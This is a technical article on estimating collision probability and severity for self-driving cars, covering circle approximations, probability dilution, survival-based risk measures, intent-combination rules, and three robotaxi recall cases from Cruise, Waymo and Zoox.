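For car B the integral is easy. Suppose B stays in its lane and the ego vehicle is passing it, so that the two cars are level and parallel, with their centres 3.5 m apart. Let both be 1.9 m wide and 4.5 m long. They touch if the centres are within 1.9 m of each other sideways, so B would have to be 1.6 m closer than estimated. If the sideways error is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then

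P = Φ((1.9 − 3.5)/σ) − Φ((−1.9 − 3.5)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The second term takes out the positions so far off that B would be clear of the ego vehicle on its other side. With σ = 0.5 m the probability is 0.0007, with 0.8 m it is 0.023 and with 1.6 m it is 0.16. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 m, a modest loss of sensor quality, multiplies the probability by 33.

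The calculation is harder when B's heading is also uncertain. A car at an angle takes up more of the road's width, so the boundary of A changes with θ, and the integral has no general formula. If the ego vehicle's position is uncertain too, there are six variables instead of three. In *Analytic Collision Risk Calculation for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, Philipp and Goehring simplify the problem by assuming that the ego vehicle follows its planned path exactly and that the other car points along its lane. They can then shrink the other car to a point and enlarge the ego vehicle to compensate, which turns its outline into an octagon. For two parallel cars, the octagon becomes a rectangle, 3.8 m wide in the running example, and the 1.9 m in the formula is half that width.

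The usual method for the full problem is Monte Carlo sampling. The software draws many combinations of position and heading from p, checks each for overlap and uses the fraction that overlap as the estimated probability. This works for vehicles of any shape, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, and the relative error is largest for small probabilities. For B at σ = 0.5 m, a run of 1,000 samples would contain no collisions about half the time. A run of 10,000 would contain about seven, give or take three.

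These fluctuations cause particular trouble for a planner that searches for the best path whose collision probability stays under a set limit. Tolksdorf and colleagues explain that such a search often ends close to the limit, where the same path can pass on one random draw and fail on the next. The search may then not converge, and the path it returns can't be reproduced. An unlucky draw can also make the estimated risk too low.

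### Circles instead of rectangles

Two circles overlap exactly when their centres are closer than the sum of their radii, and turning a circle changes nothing. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore cover each car with a row of N equal circles along its centreline. For a car of length l and width w, the smallest radius that covers the whole rectangle is

r = √((l/2N)² + w²/4)

The calculation then has four steps, of which the first three happen before the car drives off:

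1. Lay a grid of possible positions for the other car around the ego vehicle.
2. For each position and each pair of circles, compute the range of headings at which the circles overlap. Let the other car's centre be at distance ρ and bearing φ from the ego vehicle's circle, let L be the distance from that centre to the other car's circle, and let R be the sum of the radii. The range is φ + π ± arccos((L² + ρ² − R²)/(2Lρ)).
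3. Merge ranges that overlap, so that no heading counts twice.
4. While driving, insert the current estimate of the other car's position and heading, with their standard deviations. The probability of each range of headings follows from a standard formula, and a weighted sum over the grid gives P.

With three circles per car, the preparation takes about 6.5 s, according to the later risk paper by Tolksdorf and colleagues. After that, each estimate takes 0.42 ms, or 0.25 ms with two circles.

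Because the circles cover the whole car, they overlap in every position in which the cars do. The approximation of the shape can therefore only raise the estimated probability. (An error in p can still lower it, and whether such probabilities match what happens on the road is a separate matter.) How much it raises the estimate is easy to work out for B:

| Shape used for each car | Extra width per side | P at σ = 0.5 m | P at σ = 0.8 m |
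|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 0 | 0.0007 | 0.023 |
| Four circles | 0.15 m | 0.005 | 0.053 |
| Three circles | 0.26 m | 0.015 | 0.089 |
| Two circles | 0.52 m | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| One circle | 1.49 m | 0.997 | 0.96 |

With a single circle, the estimated probability of a collision is close to 1 even for an ordinary pass. Using three circles instead of two changes the first result by 12 percentage points, close to the ten points that Tolksdorf and colleagues found for two cars passing in opposite directions. At intersections, where the cars meet at right angles and their width matters less, they found only marginal differences between two circles and four.

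They regard the gain from using more than three circles as insignificant. It is small in percentage points, but with three circles B's estimated collision probability is still more than 20 times the value for its true outline. If the planner accepts probabilities up to 0.01, it will pass B when it uses four circles and refuse when it uses three. A tolerance is therefore meaningful only for a particular shape model, and developers who change one have to reset the other.

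*MoCCA* (Kern and Birkner, 2026) represents each car with a single movable circle. The software finds the closest points on the two cars' centrelines and centres a circle of radius w/√2 on each. This reduces the collision probability to a single integral over a disc. In tests on one laptop, Monte Carlo sampling with 10,000 samples took 13.5 ms on average, several fixed circles took 0.60 ms, MoCCA took 0.045 ms and one fixed circle took 0.038 ms.

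Whether that matters depends on how many estimates the planner needs. Checking one path against ten actors at 30 moments takes 300 estimates. Computed one after another, these take 4 s with sampling, 0.18 s with several fixed circles and 0.013 s with MoCCA. Sampling would be too slow for a planner that replans every 0.1 to 0.3 s and compares many paths, and with several circles the planner could check at most one path. Parallel computation would speed up all of these methods. Kern and Birkner call it an open question how fast the computation has to be for collision avoidance.

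The moving circle makes the calculation fast but leaves part of the car uncovered. If the other car's heading differs from the estimate, an uncovered corner can hit the ego vehicle in a collision that the method does not count. Kern and Birkner calculate how much the method can underestimate the collision probability for two cars, each 2.2 m wide, that pass with a gap of 1.1 m. If the heading has a standard deviation of 0.5 radians (29 degrees), the estimated probability can be up to 49.6 percentage points too low. With a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, the maximum error is less than 0.1 percentage points.

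The remedy is to enlarge the disc by a safety distance, R(1/cos(3σ) − 1), where σ is now the standard deviation of the heading. This limits the shortfall to 0.3 percentage points. The safety distance is a reasonable 15 cm when σ is 0.1 radians, but 41 m when σ is 0.5 radians, and no car could drive in traffic with that margin. So MoCCA suits actors whose heading the ego vehicle knows well, such as cars that have been in view for a while.

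Even then it isn't very accurate. In the same pass, with almost no uncertainty about the heading, MoCCA gave a collision probability of 0.325, while sampling gave 0.023. Parallel cars cause another problem, which applies when passing car B. Many pairs of points are then equally close, so the circles jump from one end of the cars to the other as they pass. Kern and Birkner list the resulting unsteadiness as a limitation.

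### How bad the collision would be

Knowing which circles overlap also shows which parts of the cars meet, and Tolksdorf and colleagues use this to estimate severity. With ego speed v, other speed u and masses m and M, they set the severity of a collision between two given circles to

s = w · mM / (2(m + M)) · K

| Collision | K |
|---|---|
| Head-on | v² + u² |
| Ego vehicle's front into the other's side | v² |
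| Other's front into the ego vehicle's side | u² |
| Ego vehicle into the other's rear | v² − u² |
| Other into the ego vehicle's rear | u² − v² |

The weight w depends on which parts of the cars collide. In the paper's example, it is 20 when a front hits a middle section, 5 when two fronts meet and 1 otherwise. The researchers chose these weights rather than deriving them from injury data. When several pairs of circles overlap, the method averages their severities. The severity calculation adds less than 0.01 ms to an estimate.

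The terms for rear-end collisions look doubtful because they use v² − u², which for a given closing speed is larger when both cars are going faster. The energy available to damage two cars travelling in the same direction depends instead on the square of their closing speed, (v − u)². The formula rates hitting a car doing 29 m/s at 30 m/s as more than twice as severe as driving into a parked car at 5 m/s, although the first collision has a twenty-fifth of the energy. In the first section, where severity followed the closing speed, a cut-in by the slower B was four times as severe as one by B at 10 m/s. With v² − u², it is 1.6 times as severe. Tolksdorf and colleagues say that developers can use more accurate severity models, and this one needs replacing for a car that may cut in.

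Their simulations also show how uncertainty reduces the effect of severity on the estimated risk. A car drives at 50 km/h into the side of a stationary ego vehicle, at the front, the middle or the rear. The severity weights for these hits are 5, 20 and 1, but the peak risks were 1.07, 1.21 and 0.69 (in units of 100,000). This is probably because the test assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 m in position and 1.5 radians in heading. The heading is then almost unknown, so hits on every part of the car contribute to all three figures.

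Severity also differs between the people involved, since a cyclist suffers far more from a collision than the passengers of the car. A driver with the ego vehicle in their blind spot is also less certain of its path than the ego vehicle is of theirs. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, simulated 683 traffic scenarios with a planner that considered the risk from every road user's point of view. Compared with a planner that considered only the ego vehicle's point of view, it raised the ego vehicle's risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk of each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. The researchers had to set the other road users' uncertainty about the ego vehicle by hand, because models of that uncertainty are at an early stage.

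In *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026) used a risk estimate of this general kind to control a real test car. The car has radar and cameras, and the system is designed for the four most frequent types of serious car-to-pedestrian crash in German accident data. When the software predicts that the car and a pedestrian will collide, it generates a set of emergency braking and steering trajectories, estimates the risk of each and of carrying on, and follows the option with the lowest risk. The car may steer only within its lane. The researchers report that accounting for noise in the detections made the decisions safer than a deterministic risk measure did, and that steering avoided some collisions that braking alone would not have.

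### When a worse sensor makes B look safer

In the running example, collision probability rises as the sensor gets worse, peaks at 0.26 when σ is 3.3 m, and then falls, reaching 0.14 at 10 m. The cars touch only if B's centre lies in a band 3.8 m wide. As the Gaussian curve spreads out, more of its probability falls inside the band at first, but then the curve becomes so low everywhere that the band holds less and less. Taken at face value, the result means that the ego vehicle could make a pass safer by using a worse sensor.

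Satellite operators met this problem first and call it probability dilution. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) explains when a falling collision probability is right and when it misleads. Suppose two satellites are certain to collide and one of them fires a faulty thruster in a random direction. A stronger push is more likely to make it miss, so more variation in its path makes the satellites safer. Recomputing the same orbits from poorer data lowers the calculated probability through the same mathematics, but the satellites are no safer, because only the estimate of their paths varies more.

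A self-driving car deals with both kinds of uncertainty at once. When B's driver might speed up or slow down, B's future position varies, so a lower probability of overlap at one particular moment is correct. When the radar is noisy, B is in one definite place, but the ego vehicle doesn't know where. Prediction software often merges the two into a single standard deviation, so nobody can tell whether a low probability reflects a safe situation or a bad measurement.

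Balch and colleagues consider the resulting false confidence worse than the paradox. For a given sensor, the calculated collision probability is highest when the best estimate puts the two objects in the same place. The third column below shows this maximum for B.

| σ | P with B estimated 3.5 m away | P with B estimated at 0 m | Does B's 2σ range reach the band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.0007 | 0.9999 | No |
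| 0.8 m | 0.023 | 0.98 | Just |
| 1.6 m | 0.16 | 0.77 | Yes |
| 3.3 m | 0.26 | 0.44 | Yes |
| 10 m | 0.14 | 0.15 | Yes |

With a standard deviation of 10 m, the calculated collision probability is 0.14 if B is in the next lane and 0.15 if B is directly in the ego vehicle's path, so the car would be at least 85% confident of safety whatever its sensors had measured. The effect is more extreme in orbit. If the uncertainty is ten times the combined size of two satellites, the analyst will always be at least 99.5% confident that they will miss, even if they are about to collide. Balch and colleagues prove a general version, the false confidence theorem. Any continuous probability distribution for a fixed but unknown quantity assigns little probability to a small enough region around the true value, so the false claim that the value lies outside that region nearly always gets high confidence.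 The theorem does not show that the false claim matters in practice, but for a car, the claim that B is not in its path does matter.

One remedy is to act on very low probabilities. A NASA team treats any probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold catches 91% of impending head-on collisions when the uncertainty is ten times the combined size, 65% at twenty times and none above about 34 times. The remedy works better on the road, because errors are much smaller relative to the vehicles. A car that brakes at a probability of 0.2 never brakes for B once σ exceeds 7.5 m, but if it brakes at 0.01, that limit rises to 150 m. In the studies of circles and severity described above, σ is between 0.5 and 1.5 m.

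Other researchers have proposed measures that never fall as uncertainty grows. For B, such a measure could stay at the peak of 0.26 for every sensor with an error above 3.3 m. Balch and colleagues object that these fixes rest only on the feeling that dilution must be wrong. They recommend dropping the probability and instead drawing a region around each estimated position, sized to contain the true position with a chosen confidence. The operator then manoeuvres whenever the regions overlap.

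The last column of the table applies this to B, with a range of two standard deviations on either side. Such a range excludes the true position about 5% of the time, however accurate the sensor is, so the rule misses at most about 5% of real collision courses. Its weakness is the opposite of dilution, because it becomes too cautious when the position is uncertain. With any σ above 0.8 m, it would prevent the ego vehicle from passing B, which would hold up a lot of traffic on a road with two lanes in the same direction.

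A probability is therefore better for choosing between paths, while a range is better for checking that the sensors are good enough for that choice.

### From single instants to the whole pass

All the figures so far are for a single moment, but a pass lasts longer. The ego vehicle is alongside some part of B for 1.8 s (two car lengths, 9 m, at a relative speed of 5 m/s), or 18 steps of 0.1 s. If σ is 0.8 m, the collision probability at each step is 0.023, and these add up to 0.41. Halving the step length doubles the sum to 0.82, although the pass is the same. With σ = 1.6 m and the original steps, the sum is 2.8, which cannot be a probability because it is greater than 1.

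The sum is wrong because the position errors at different moments are not independent. If the sensor places B half a metre too far to the left now, it will probably do so a tenth of a second later too. If the error stays the same during the whole pass, that one error determines whether the cars touch, so the probability for all 1.8 s is still 0.023.

Philipp and Goehring therefore distinguish the probability that two cars overlap at a given moment from the probability that a collision begins at some time during a period. The highest single-moment value gives the probability for the whole period when B has a constant sideways error, but not when the time of the collision is uncertain. They simulated an object approaching the ego vehicle diagonally from the front. The probability of a collision during the period levelled off at about 22%, while the single-moment value never rose above roughly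 half of that. The object arrived early in some simulated futures and late in others, so no single moment included all the collisions. When they reduced the uncertainty, the two values were much closer.

They solve this by calculating how fast probability flows into the octagon across its edges and adding up this flow over time. This takes 0.3 ms for a 10 s trajectory, compared with 266 ms for sampling. It also partly corrects the dilution problem. Uncertainty about a car's position along the road lowers the probability of overlap at each moment, but if the car is in the ego vehicle's path, adding up the flow over time makes up for this reduction. The method does not correct dilution from uncertainty about the car's sideways position.

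### A rate of collision and a rate of escape

*Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support* (Eggert and Puphal, 2017), from Honda's European research institute, instead uses survival analysis, a branch of statistics that deals with how long something lasts before an event ends it. Here the predicted future ends with either a collision or an "escape", meaning any action or disturbance that makes the prediction invalid before the collision can happen, such as a driver looking up and braking.

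Let λ be the collision rate and ε the escape rate, both per second, and let S(s) be the probability that neither event has happened s seconds from now. In a short interval Δt, the chance of either event is (λ + ε)Δt, so

S(s + Δt) = S(s) · (1 − (λ + ε)Δt)

As Δt shrinks towards zero, this becomes

S(s) = exp(−∫ (λ + ε) ds′), with the integral running from 0 to s

For a collision to happen at time s, the predicted future must have lasted that long and then end in a collision, which has the probability density λ(s)S(s). The risk over a horizon T is therefore

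R = ∫ λ(s) S(s) ds, from 0 to T

If both rates are constant, the integral has a simple solution:

R = λ/(λ + ε) · (1 − exp(−(λ + ε)T))

With a collision rate of 0.05 per second, an escape rate of 0.5 per second and the 3 s horizon of the running example, the risk is 0.091 × 0.81 = 0.073. The probability of an escape is 0.73, and the probability of neither a collision nor an escape within the horizon is 0.19. Without escapes, the risk would be 1 − exp(−0.15) = 0.139, nearly twice as high. The difference grows with the horizon, because the risk approaches 1 without escapes but never exceeds 0.091 with them.

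The escape rate also reduces the weight of danger further in the future. One second of danger at 0.05 per second adds 0.038 to the risk if it starts now and 0.014 if it starts in two seconds. The planner in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* does something similar with a discount function that its designers choose freely. Eggert and Puphal derive the discount from the escape rate, but they still have to choose that rate.

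The escape rate is a constant in their model, which is a serious gap. A car with an empty lane beside it gets the same chance of escape as a car boxed in by trucks, although a collision probability close to the 0.139 would be more appropriate for the boxed-in car. Tying the escape rate to the share of open escape routes would account for the geometry of the scenario, but neither of the Honda papers does this. The model also assumes that every departure from the prediction lowers the risk. That is sensible for two cars on a collision course, but B is driving harmlessly in the next lane, where the dangerous departure is a cut-in. The calculation needs a separate prediction for that.

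For the collision rate, Eggert and Puphal use a function that falls exponentially with the predicted distance between the cars. The Risk Spot Detector of Puphal and colleagues instead divides the overlap between two Gaussian curves, one for each car's position, by the length of the time step. The overlap treats cars as points. With σ = 0.8 m for B, multiplying the overlap by the 3.8 m width of the band gives 0.00013, but the correct figure is 0.023. Puphal and colleagues compensate by setting the starting spread so that six standard deviations equal 4 m, the average length of a vehicle, which means that part of the spread represents the car's body and not uncertainty about its position.

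They also shape the curves to fit the road. A round curve would assign the same risk to passing parallel to another car as to crossing its path at the same distance, so they stretch the curve along the direction of travel. On bends, where a long straight curve would extend into the oncoming lane, they replace it with a chain of smaller curves that follows the road.

Eggert and Puphal present the result as a proper probability, but the pass of B suggests reading it more loosely. The model converts a probability of 0.023 in every tenth of a second to a collision rate of 0.23 per second, which gives a risk of 0.34 over 1.8 s without escapes. If the sensor's error is constant, the true risk is 0.023. The model's figure is higher because it in effect treats every step as a new, independent chance of collision. Its output is therefore better suited to ranking situations than to predicting how often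 they end in a crash.

### Warnings before recorded crashes

It did well as a ranking in a small test. Eggert and Puphal took 14 reconstructed crashes from the German In-Depth Accident Study, seven between cars following each other and seven at intersections. They altered each crash to create a near-crash and a clear miss, which made 42 scenarios. Every measure used the same prediction, that both cars would hold their speed, and triggered an alarm when its risk value passed 0.7. "Time to closest encounter" extends time to collision to cars that pass without touching.

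| Measure | Average warning, following | Average warning, intersection | False alarms in 14 near-crashes | False alarms in 14 clear misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.76 s | – | – | – |
| Time to closest encounter | 0.47 s | 0.45 s | 11 | 2 |
| Gaussian overlap alone | 1.36 s | 0.85 s | 13 | 2 |
| Survival model | 1.46 s | 1.14 s | 3 | 0 |

The survival model gave the earliest warnings and by far the fewest false alarms. Puphal and colleagues later quoted its warning time as "at least 1.1 s", but that figure is the lower of the two averages, so some crashes came with less warning. With the brakes from the running example, a car heading for a stationary obstacle at 50 km/h has to start braking about 1.2 s before it would hit the obstacle to avoid a crash. An average warning of 1.14 s would make many such crashes milder without preventing them.

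The false-alarm results are less impressive than they look. To turn a car-following crash into a near-crash, the researchers moved one car sideways until the two passed 7 m apart, two full lanes. Car B, in the next lane, is half as far away. The survival model raised no alarm at 7 m, but that is little evidence of how it would behave in an ordinary pass. Remarkably, the other two measures raised the alarm in all seven of these cases. The researchers also chose each measure's settings so that its peak in a near-crash exceeded 0.5, not far below the alarm threshold. Other settings might change the ranking.

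Puphal and colleagues then ran the Risk Spot Detector on recorded traffic from Lankershim Boulevard in Los Angeles, with about 1,000 vehicles in 15 minutes. They compared it with time to collision and with time headway, the gap to the car in front divided by the ego vehicle's speed. Headway mainly detected cars following closely at high speed. Time to collision missed those cars because their closing speed is near zero, but it detected cars approaching a queue at an intersection. The Risk Spot Detector detected both. When it included all vehicles within 50 m, it gave its highest values to cars standing in a queue while another approached fast from behind.

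Puphal and colleagues conclude that their measure is more selective and produces fewer false alarms. Their maps do show its highest values clustering in fewer places, but the recording contains no crashes, so it can't show which alarms were false. The test also gave all three measures the path each car later drove, so they had to predict only its speed. If car B had been on the boulevard, the software would have had its path from the start, including any cut-in.

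## Three robotaxi crashes that followed wrong predictions

Unlike the software in the Los Angeles test, a robotaxi has to predict the path that each car will take. Robotaxis from Cruise (San Francisco, 2022), Waymo (Phoenix, 2023) and Zoox (Las Vegas, 2025) crashed after predicting a car's path wrongly. Each company filed a safety recall with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. A recall normally tells owners to bring their cars in for repair, but these companies controlled all the affected vehicles and had updated the software before filing. The filings are therefore useful mainly as public accounts of what went wrong.

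### Why stopping failed in San Francisco

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car travelling east on Geary Boulevard began a left turn into Spruce Street on a green light. The turn was "unprotected", meaning that the car had no green arrow giving it priority over oncoming traffic. An oncoming Toyota Prius was travelling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in a lane for buses and right turns. Cruise reported these details to California's motor vehicle department, and its account is available from the AI Incident Database as *Report of a Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2022).

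According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that the Prius would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner then braked hard to prevent a front-end collision. The Prius instead went straight and hit the rear right side of the Cruise car, which had stopped partway through its turn. People in both cars received treatment for minor injuries.

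| | Prius turns right | Prius goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise car stops mid-turn | No contact | Prius hits its rear right side (the actual crash) |
| Cruise car keeps turning | Possible front-end collision | Probably no contact |

The last entry is inferred from the damage to the right rear door, panel and wheel. Only about the last two metres of the car were still in the way, and a car turning at 5 m/s covers that distance in 0.4 s.

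Braking is safe in the running example because the ego vehicle stays in its own lane and B is moving away from the space behind it. But a car that stops halfway through a left turn blocks another vehicle's lane. Stopping would have been safe before the turn began, but after that it was one of two risky choices.

Cruise also describes the decision as a choice between two risks, in which the software picked the one with less potential for a serious collision. Suppose the front-end collision would have been three times as harmful as the hit on the rear side. Stopping then has the lower expected harm whenever the probability of a right turn is above 0.25. Even a rather unsure prediction of a right turn could therefore have justified braking, and the weak point is the prediction itself.

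The Prius's lane suggested that it would turn right, but its speed made that less likely. A tight city corner has a radius of about 10 m, and taking it at 40 mph would require more than three times the grip of ordinary tyres. The Prius would first have had to slow to about 20 mph, which takes about 16 m of hard braking. Cruise does not say whether the Prius was slowing down, or how far away it was when the software made its prediction.

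It is also unclear whether the driver ever intended to turn. In the account to California, the Prius drove straight into the intersection from the turn lane. In the recall filing, it "suddenly moved out of the right-turn lane" after the Cruise car had braked. If the driver was about to turn and swerved to get around the stopped car, the prediction was correct until the Cruise car braked in response to it.

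The police report, as quoted by Cruise, found that the Prius was the "party at most fault" because of its speed in a right-turn-only lane. Even so, Cruise concluded that its next software release would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision.

After the crash, Cruise stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns and reduced the area in which they drove. On 6 July it installed the new release with better prediction on all 80 affected vehicles, and then gradually resumed the turns. It filed the recall in late August. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the original submission, states that NHTSA had suggested a recall as the way to inform the public.

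Cruise counted one such event in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. With only one event, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 22,000 to one in several million. Most of those turns presumably involved no speeding car in the opposite turn lane, so the figure also doesn't measure how often the software would fail when there was one.

### A pickup that did not move the way it pointed

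On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along a shared centre turn lane. The pickup's front wheels were turned to one side, so it trailed at an angle, partly in the next traffic lane. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane, and its front left corner touched the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car touched the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes both contacts as low-speed. Neither car had riders, and nobody was hurt.

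Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the software's incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the truck and the pickup. Waymo has not published the predicted path, but a simple calculation shows how large such an error can be. If the pickup moved at 10 m/s with its body 20 degrees off its direction of travel, software that expects vehicles to move the way they point would predict a sideways drift of 3.4 m/s, enough to cross a lane in about a second. The real pickup stayed half in the Waymo car's lane.

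The Waymo cars probably had enough room to brake. They were approaching slowly from behind, and braking would have been safe whatever the pickup did, much as it is for car B. But nothing indicated that they needed to brake.

The two crashes with the same pickup also show that prediction errors are not independent across a fleet. Both cars ran the same software, so if one mispredicted a scene, the other was likely to make the same error. Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December 2023 and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024.

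### Speed and an overconfident prediction in Las Vegas

On 8 April 2025, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas hit a passenger car that had been coming out of a driveway and then stopped. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane. According to the company's public statement, reproduced in James (2025), *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident*, the robotaxi slowed and steered right, but the other car yielded and stayed in the shoulder lane. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit it. No one was injured.

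Steering right makes sense if the other car is about to cross from right to left, because the robotaxi can then pass behind it. Once that car stops at the edge of the road, the same manoeuvre leads straight towards it. (Zoox does not say which side the driveway was on, but the shoulder lane suggests the right.)

Zoox's two accounts differ on how the car approached. Zoox said publicly that the car was "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane, but the defect in its filing involves a vehicle that creeps forward and then stops. The difference affects how reasonable the prediction was, because a car that comes out fast is much more likely to keep going than one that is inching forward.

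Two days after the crash, Zoox found through simulation and analysis that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. A faster car needs more distance to stop, so it may not have time to correct a wrong prediction. With the brakes of the running example, a car needs 21 m to stop from 35 mph and 33 m from 45 mph. If the robotaxi recognizes that the other car is blocking its way when it is only 25 m away, a robotaxi traveling at 35 mph stops with 4 m to spare, while one traveling at 45 mph hits the car at 24 mph.

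Zoox used this result on 10 April, when it resumed driverless service with the overconfident predictor in areas where the maximum speed was below 40 mph. It released the corrected software to all 270 affected vehicles on 16 and 17 April. Zoox calls the contact unavoidable, but this can be true only of the last moments. Before that, a lower speed or a less confident prediction would have left the robotaxi able to avoid it.

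### Turning several intents into one number

In San Francisco and Las Vegas, the software responded to the intent that looked dangerous, and the crash happened when the other driver did something else. A right turn by the Prius would have endangered the Cruise car if it had kept moving, but stopping put it in danger if the Prius went straight. Because the danger of each intent depends on what the car does, a planner has to check every manoeuvre against every intent before it combines the results.

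Let pⱼ be the probability of intent j, and let Pⱼ(m) be the collision probability if the actor has that intent and the ego vehicle carries out manoeuvre m. (The previous section explained how to calculate Pⱼ(m) when positions are uncertain.) There are three common ways to combine them:

- weighted sum: Σ pⱼ Pⱼ(m)
- worst intent: the largest Pⱼ(m), however unlikely that intent is
- most likely intent: Pⱼ(m) for the intent with the highest pⱼ

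For car B, with exact positions, each Pⱼ(m) is either 0 or 1. The table compares the rules, including when a faulty predictor gives the cut-in a probability of 0.02 instead of the correct 0.2.

| Manoeuvre | Weighted sum, cut-in at 0.2 | Weighted sum, cut-in at 0.02 | Worst intent | Most likely intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane, hold speed | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep lane, brake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
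| Move left, hold speed | 0.8 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |

The weighted sum carries the predictor's error into the risk estimate. Keeping lane and speed has a collision probability of 0.2, but the car's estimate is 0.02, so a planner with a risk limit of 0.05 will drive on. The worst-intent rule gives 1 for both the true and the predicted probabilities because it ignores them.

However, the rule can't distinguish a manoeuvre that fails one time in five from one that fails four times in five. If a truck close behind made braking dangerous too, all three manoeuvres would score 1 and the rule couldn't rank them. Keeping the lane would still score better than moving left under the weighted sum.

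A worst-intent rule would not have prevented the San Francisco crash either. Both stopping and continuing could end in a collision, so the rule would have required comparing the severity of the two. If the front-end collision was worse, as Cruise believed, the car would have braked under the rule.

Changing the weights on the intents also doesn't help when the true future is missing from the list, as may have happened in Phoenix. If the software considers only pickups that move the way they point, no set of weights will account for one that keeps moving at an angle. Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, measured how often this kind of gap occurs in simulated driving. Their predictor gives each actor six possible futures, and 2.8% of the ego trajectories it rated as having zero risk hit another road user. With a simpler predictor that assumed constant speed and direction, the figure was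 8.9%. A worst-intent rule would also have passed these trajectories, because no rule can count a collision that appears in none of the predicted futures.

### A pipeline that warns against the weighted sum

Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, warn that a weighted sum can underestimate risk when an unlikely intent has a high collision probability. Their pipeline, which appeared in October, keeps the intents separate for as long as it can:

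1. Run one tracking filter for each manoeuvre that the road allows, such as going straight, turning left or turning right. The better a filter fits the measurements, the higher the probability of its intent.
2. Predict a path for each intent, together with its uncertainty.
3. For each intent, find the predicted point of closest approach and calculate Pⱼ = 1 − Φ(d/σ). Here d is the gap between circles drawn around the two vehicles, and σ is the combined uncertainty of their positions in that direction.
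4. Take the most likely intent. If its collision probability is at most 0.01, leave the ego vehicle's whole lane open. Otherwise, close off the area that the other car is predicted to pass through.
5. Plan a path within the part of the lane that remains open.

Xu and colleagues reject the weighted sum because it can give too little weight to an unlikely but dangerous intent, yet their rule in step 4 gives such an intent no weight. Car B's most likely intent is to stay in its lane, so the rule assigns a risk of 0 to holding speed, where the weighted sum gives 0.2. That risk stays at 0 until a cut-in becomes more likely than not.

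They partly address this problem. When two intents are about equally probable, the filters disagree about the other car's state. This increases σ and therefore the collision probability of the intent that the pipeline acts on. But before B starts to move, both filters place it at nearly the same spot in the left lane, so their disagreement adds almost nothing to σ. The safeguard becomes stronger as the manoeuvre proceeds. That may be soon enough when B travels at 10 m/s and the ego vehicle has 1.8 s to start braking, but it is unlikely to be when B is slower and the ego vehicle has a quarter of a second.

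The pipeline's designers tested it in the setting they built it for, simulating 100 encounters between two vehicles at a four-way intersection without signals, where the other vehicle went straight, left or right at random. The pipeline had no collisions. A planner that assumed constant speed and direction collided in 36% of the trials, and in 94.6% of those where the other vehicle turned left. A third planner, which built a probability limit into its search for a path, collided in 10%. It often found no path within that limit and had to repeat its last workable command.

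No collisions in 100 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The comparison also doesn't test the warning, since none of the planners used a weighted sum over intents. In the run most relevant to the three robotaxi crashes, Xu and colleagues replaced the intent estimate with a random one that the planner treated as certain. The random estimate was wrong two times out of three, and the collision rate rose from 0 to 29%. These confident errors about intent caused far more collisions than removing the path forecasts (9%) or the allowance for position errors (5%).

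### Caution for the first second

A planner can also apply different rules to different parts of its plan. Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, trained a planner that scores 512 possible trajectories for the car against six joint futures of the whole scene. For the first second of each trajectory, it uses the score from the worst future. After that, it weights each future's score by its probability. This follows the logic of contingency planning, since the car can still revise everything after the first second.

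The planner was tested on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded driving, by counting how often its planned path would have hit something within 1, 2 and 3 s. The average collision rate was 0.07% when training accounted for collisions in all the predicted futures and 0.12% when it used only the most likely future, though the second version's paths were closer to those of human drivers. Both versions chose paths with the mixed rule, so this result supports considering unlikely futures in training but does not show that the mixed rule beats a weighted sum or a worst-intent rule.

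The difference is also small, about three of the roughly 6,000 frames in the test data. The test also compares plans only with recordings, in which nobody reacts to the ego vehicle.

The mixed rule may also make no difference for car B. If the ego vehicle holds its speed and B cuts in, they collide after 2.4 s, or 1.2 s for the slower B. Both times fall after the first second, the only period in which the rule is cautious. If the scores reflect only the collision itself, the weighted sum determines the result, and it still uses the faulty predictor's 0.02. A better test for the first second is whether the ego vehicle will still have a safe response at the end of it, which is the test used by CoSel and the contingency planners described earlier.

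CoSel receives candidate paths from a separate planner, along with detections from roadside sensors and other connected cars. It calculates the probability that a path stays free of collisions as

P(safe) = Π (1 − eᵢqᵢ)

where eᵢ is the probability that actor i exists at all, and qᵢ is the combined probability of those of its futures in which it touches the ego vehicle. This is a weighted sum for each actor, multiplied across actors as if they moved independently. A path passes if P(safe) is at least 0.7. For B alone it is 0.8, so the ego vehicle may hold its speed. With a second car equally likely to cut in, it falls to 0.64 and the path fails.

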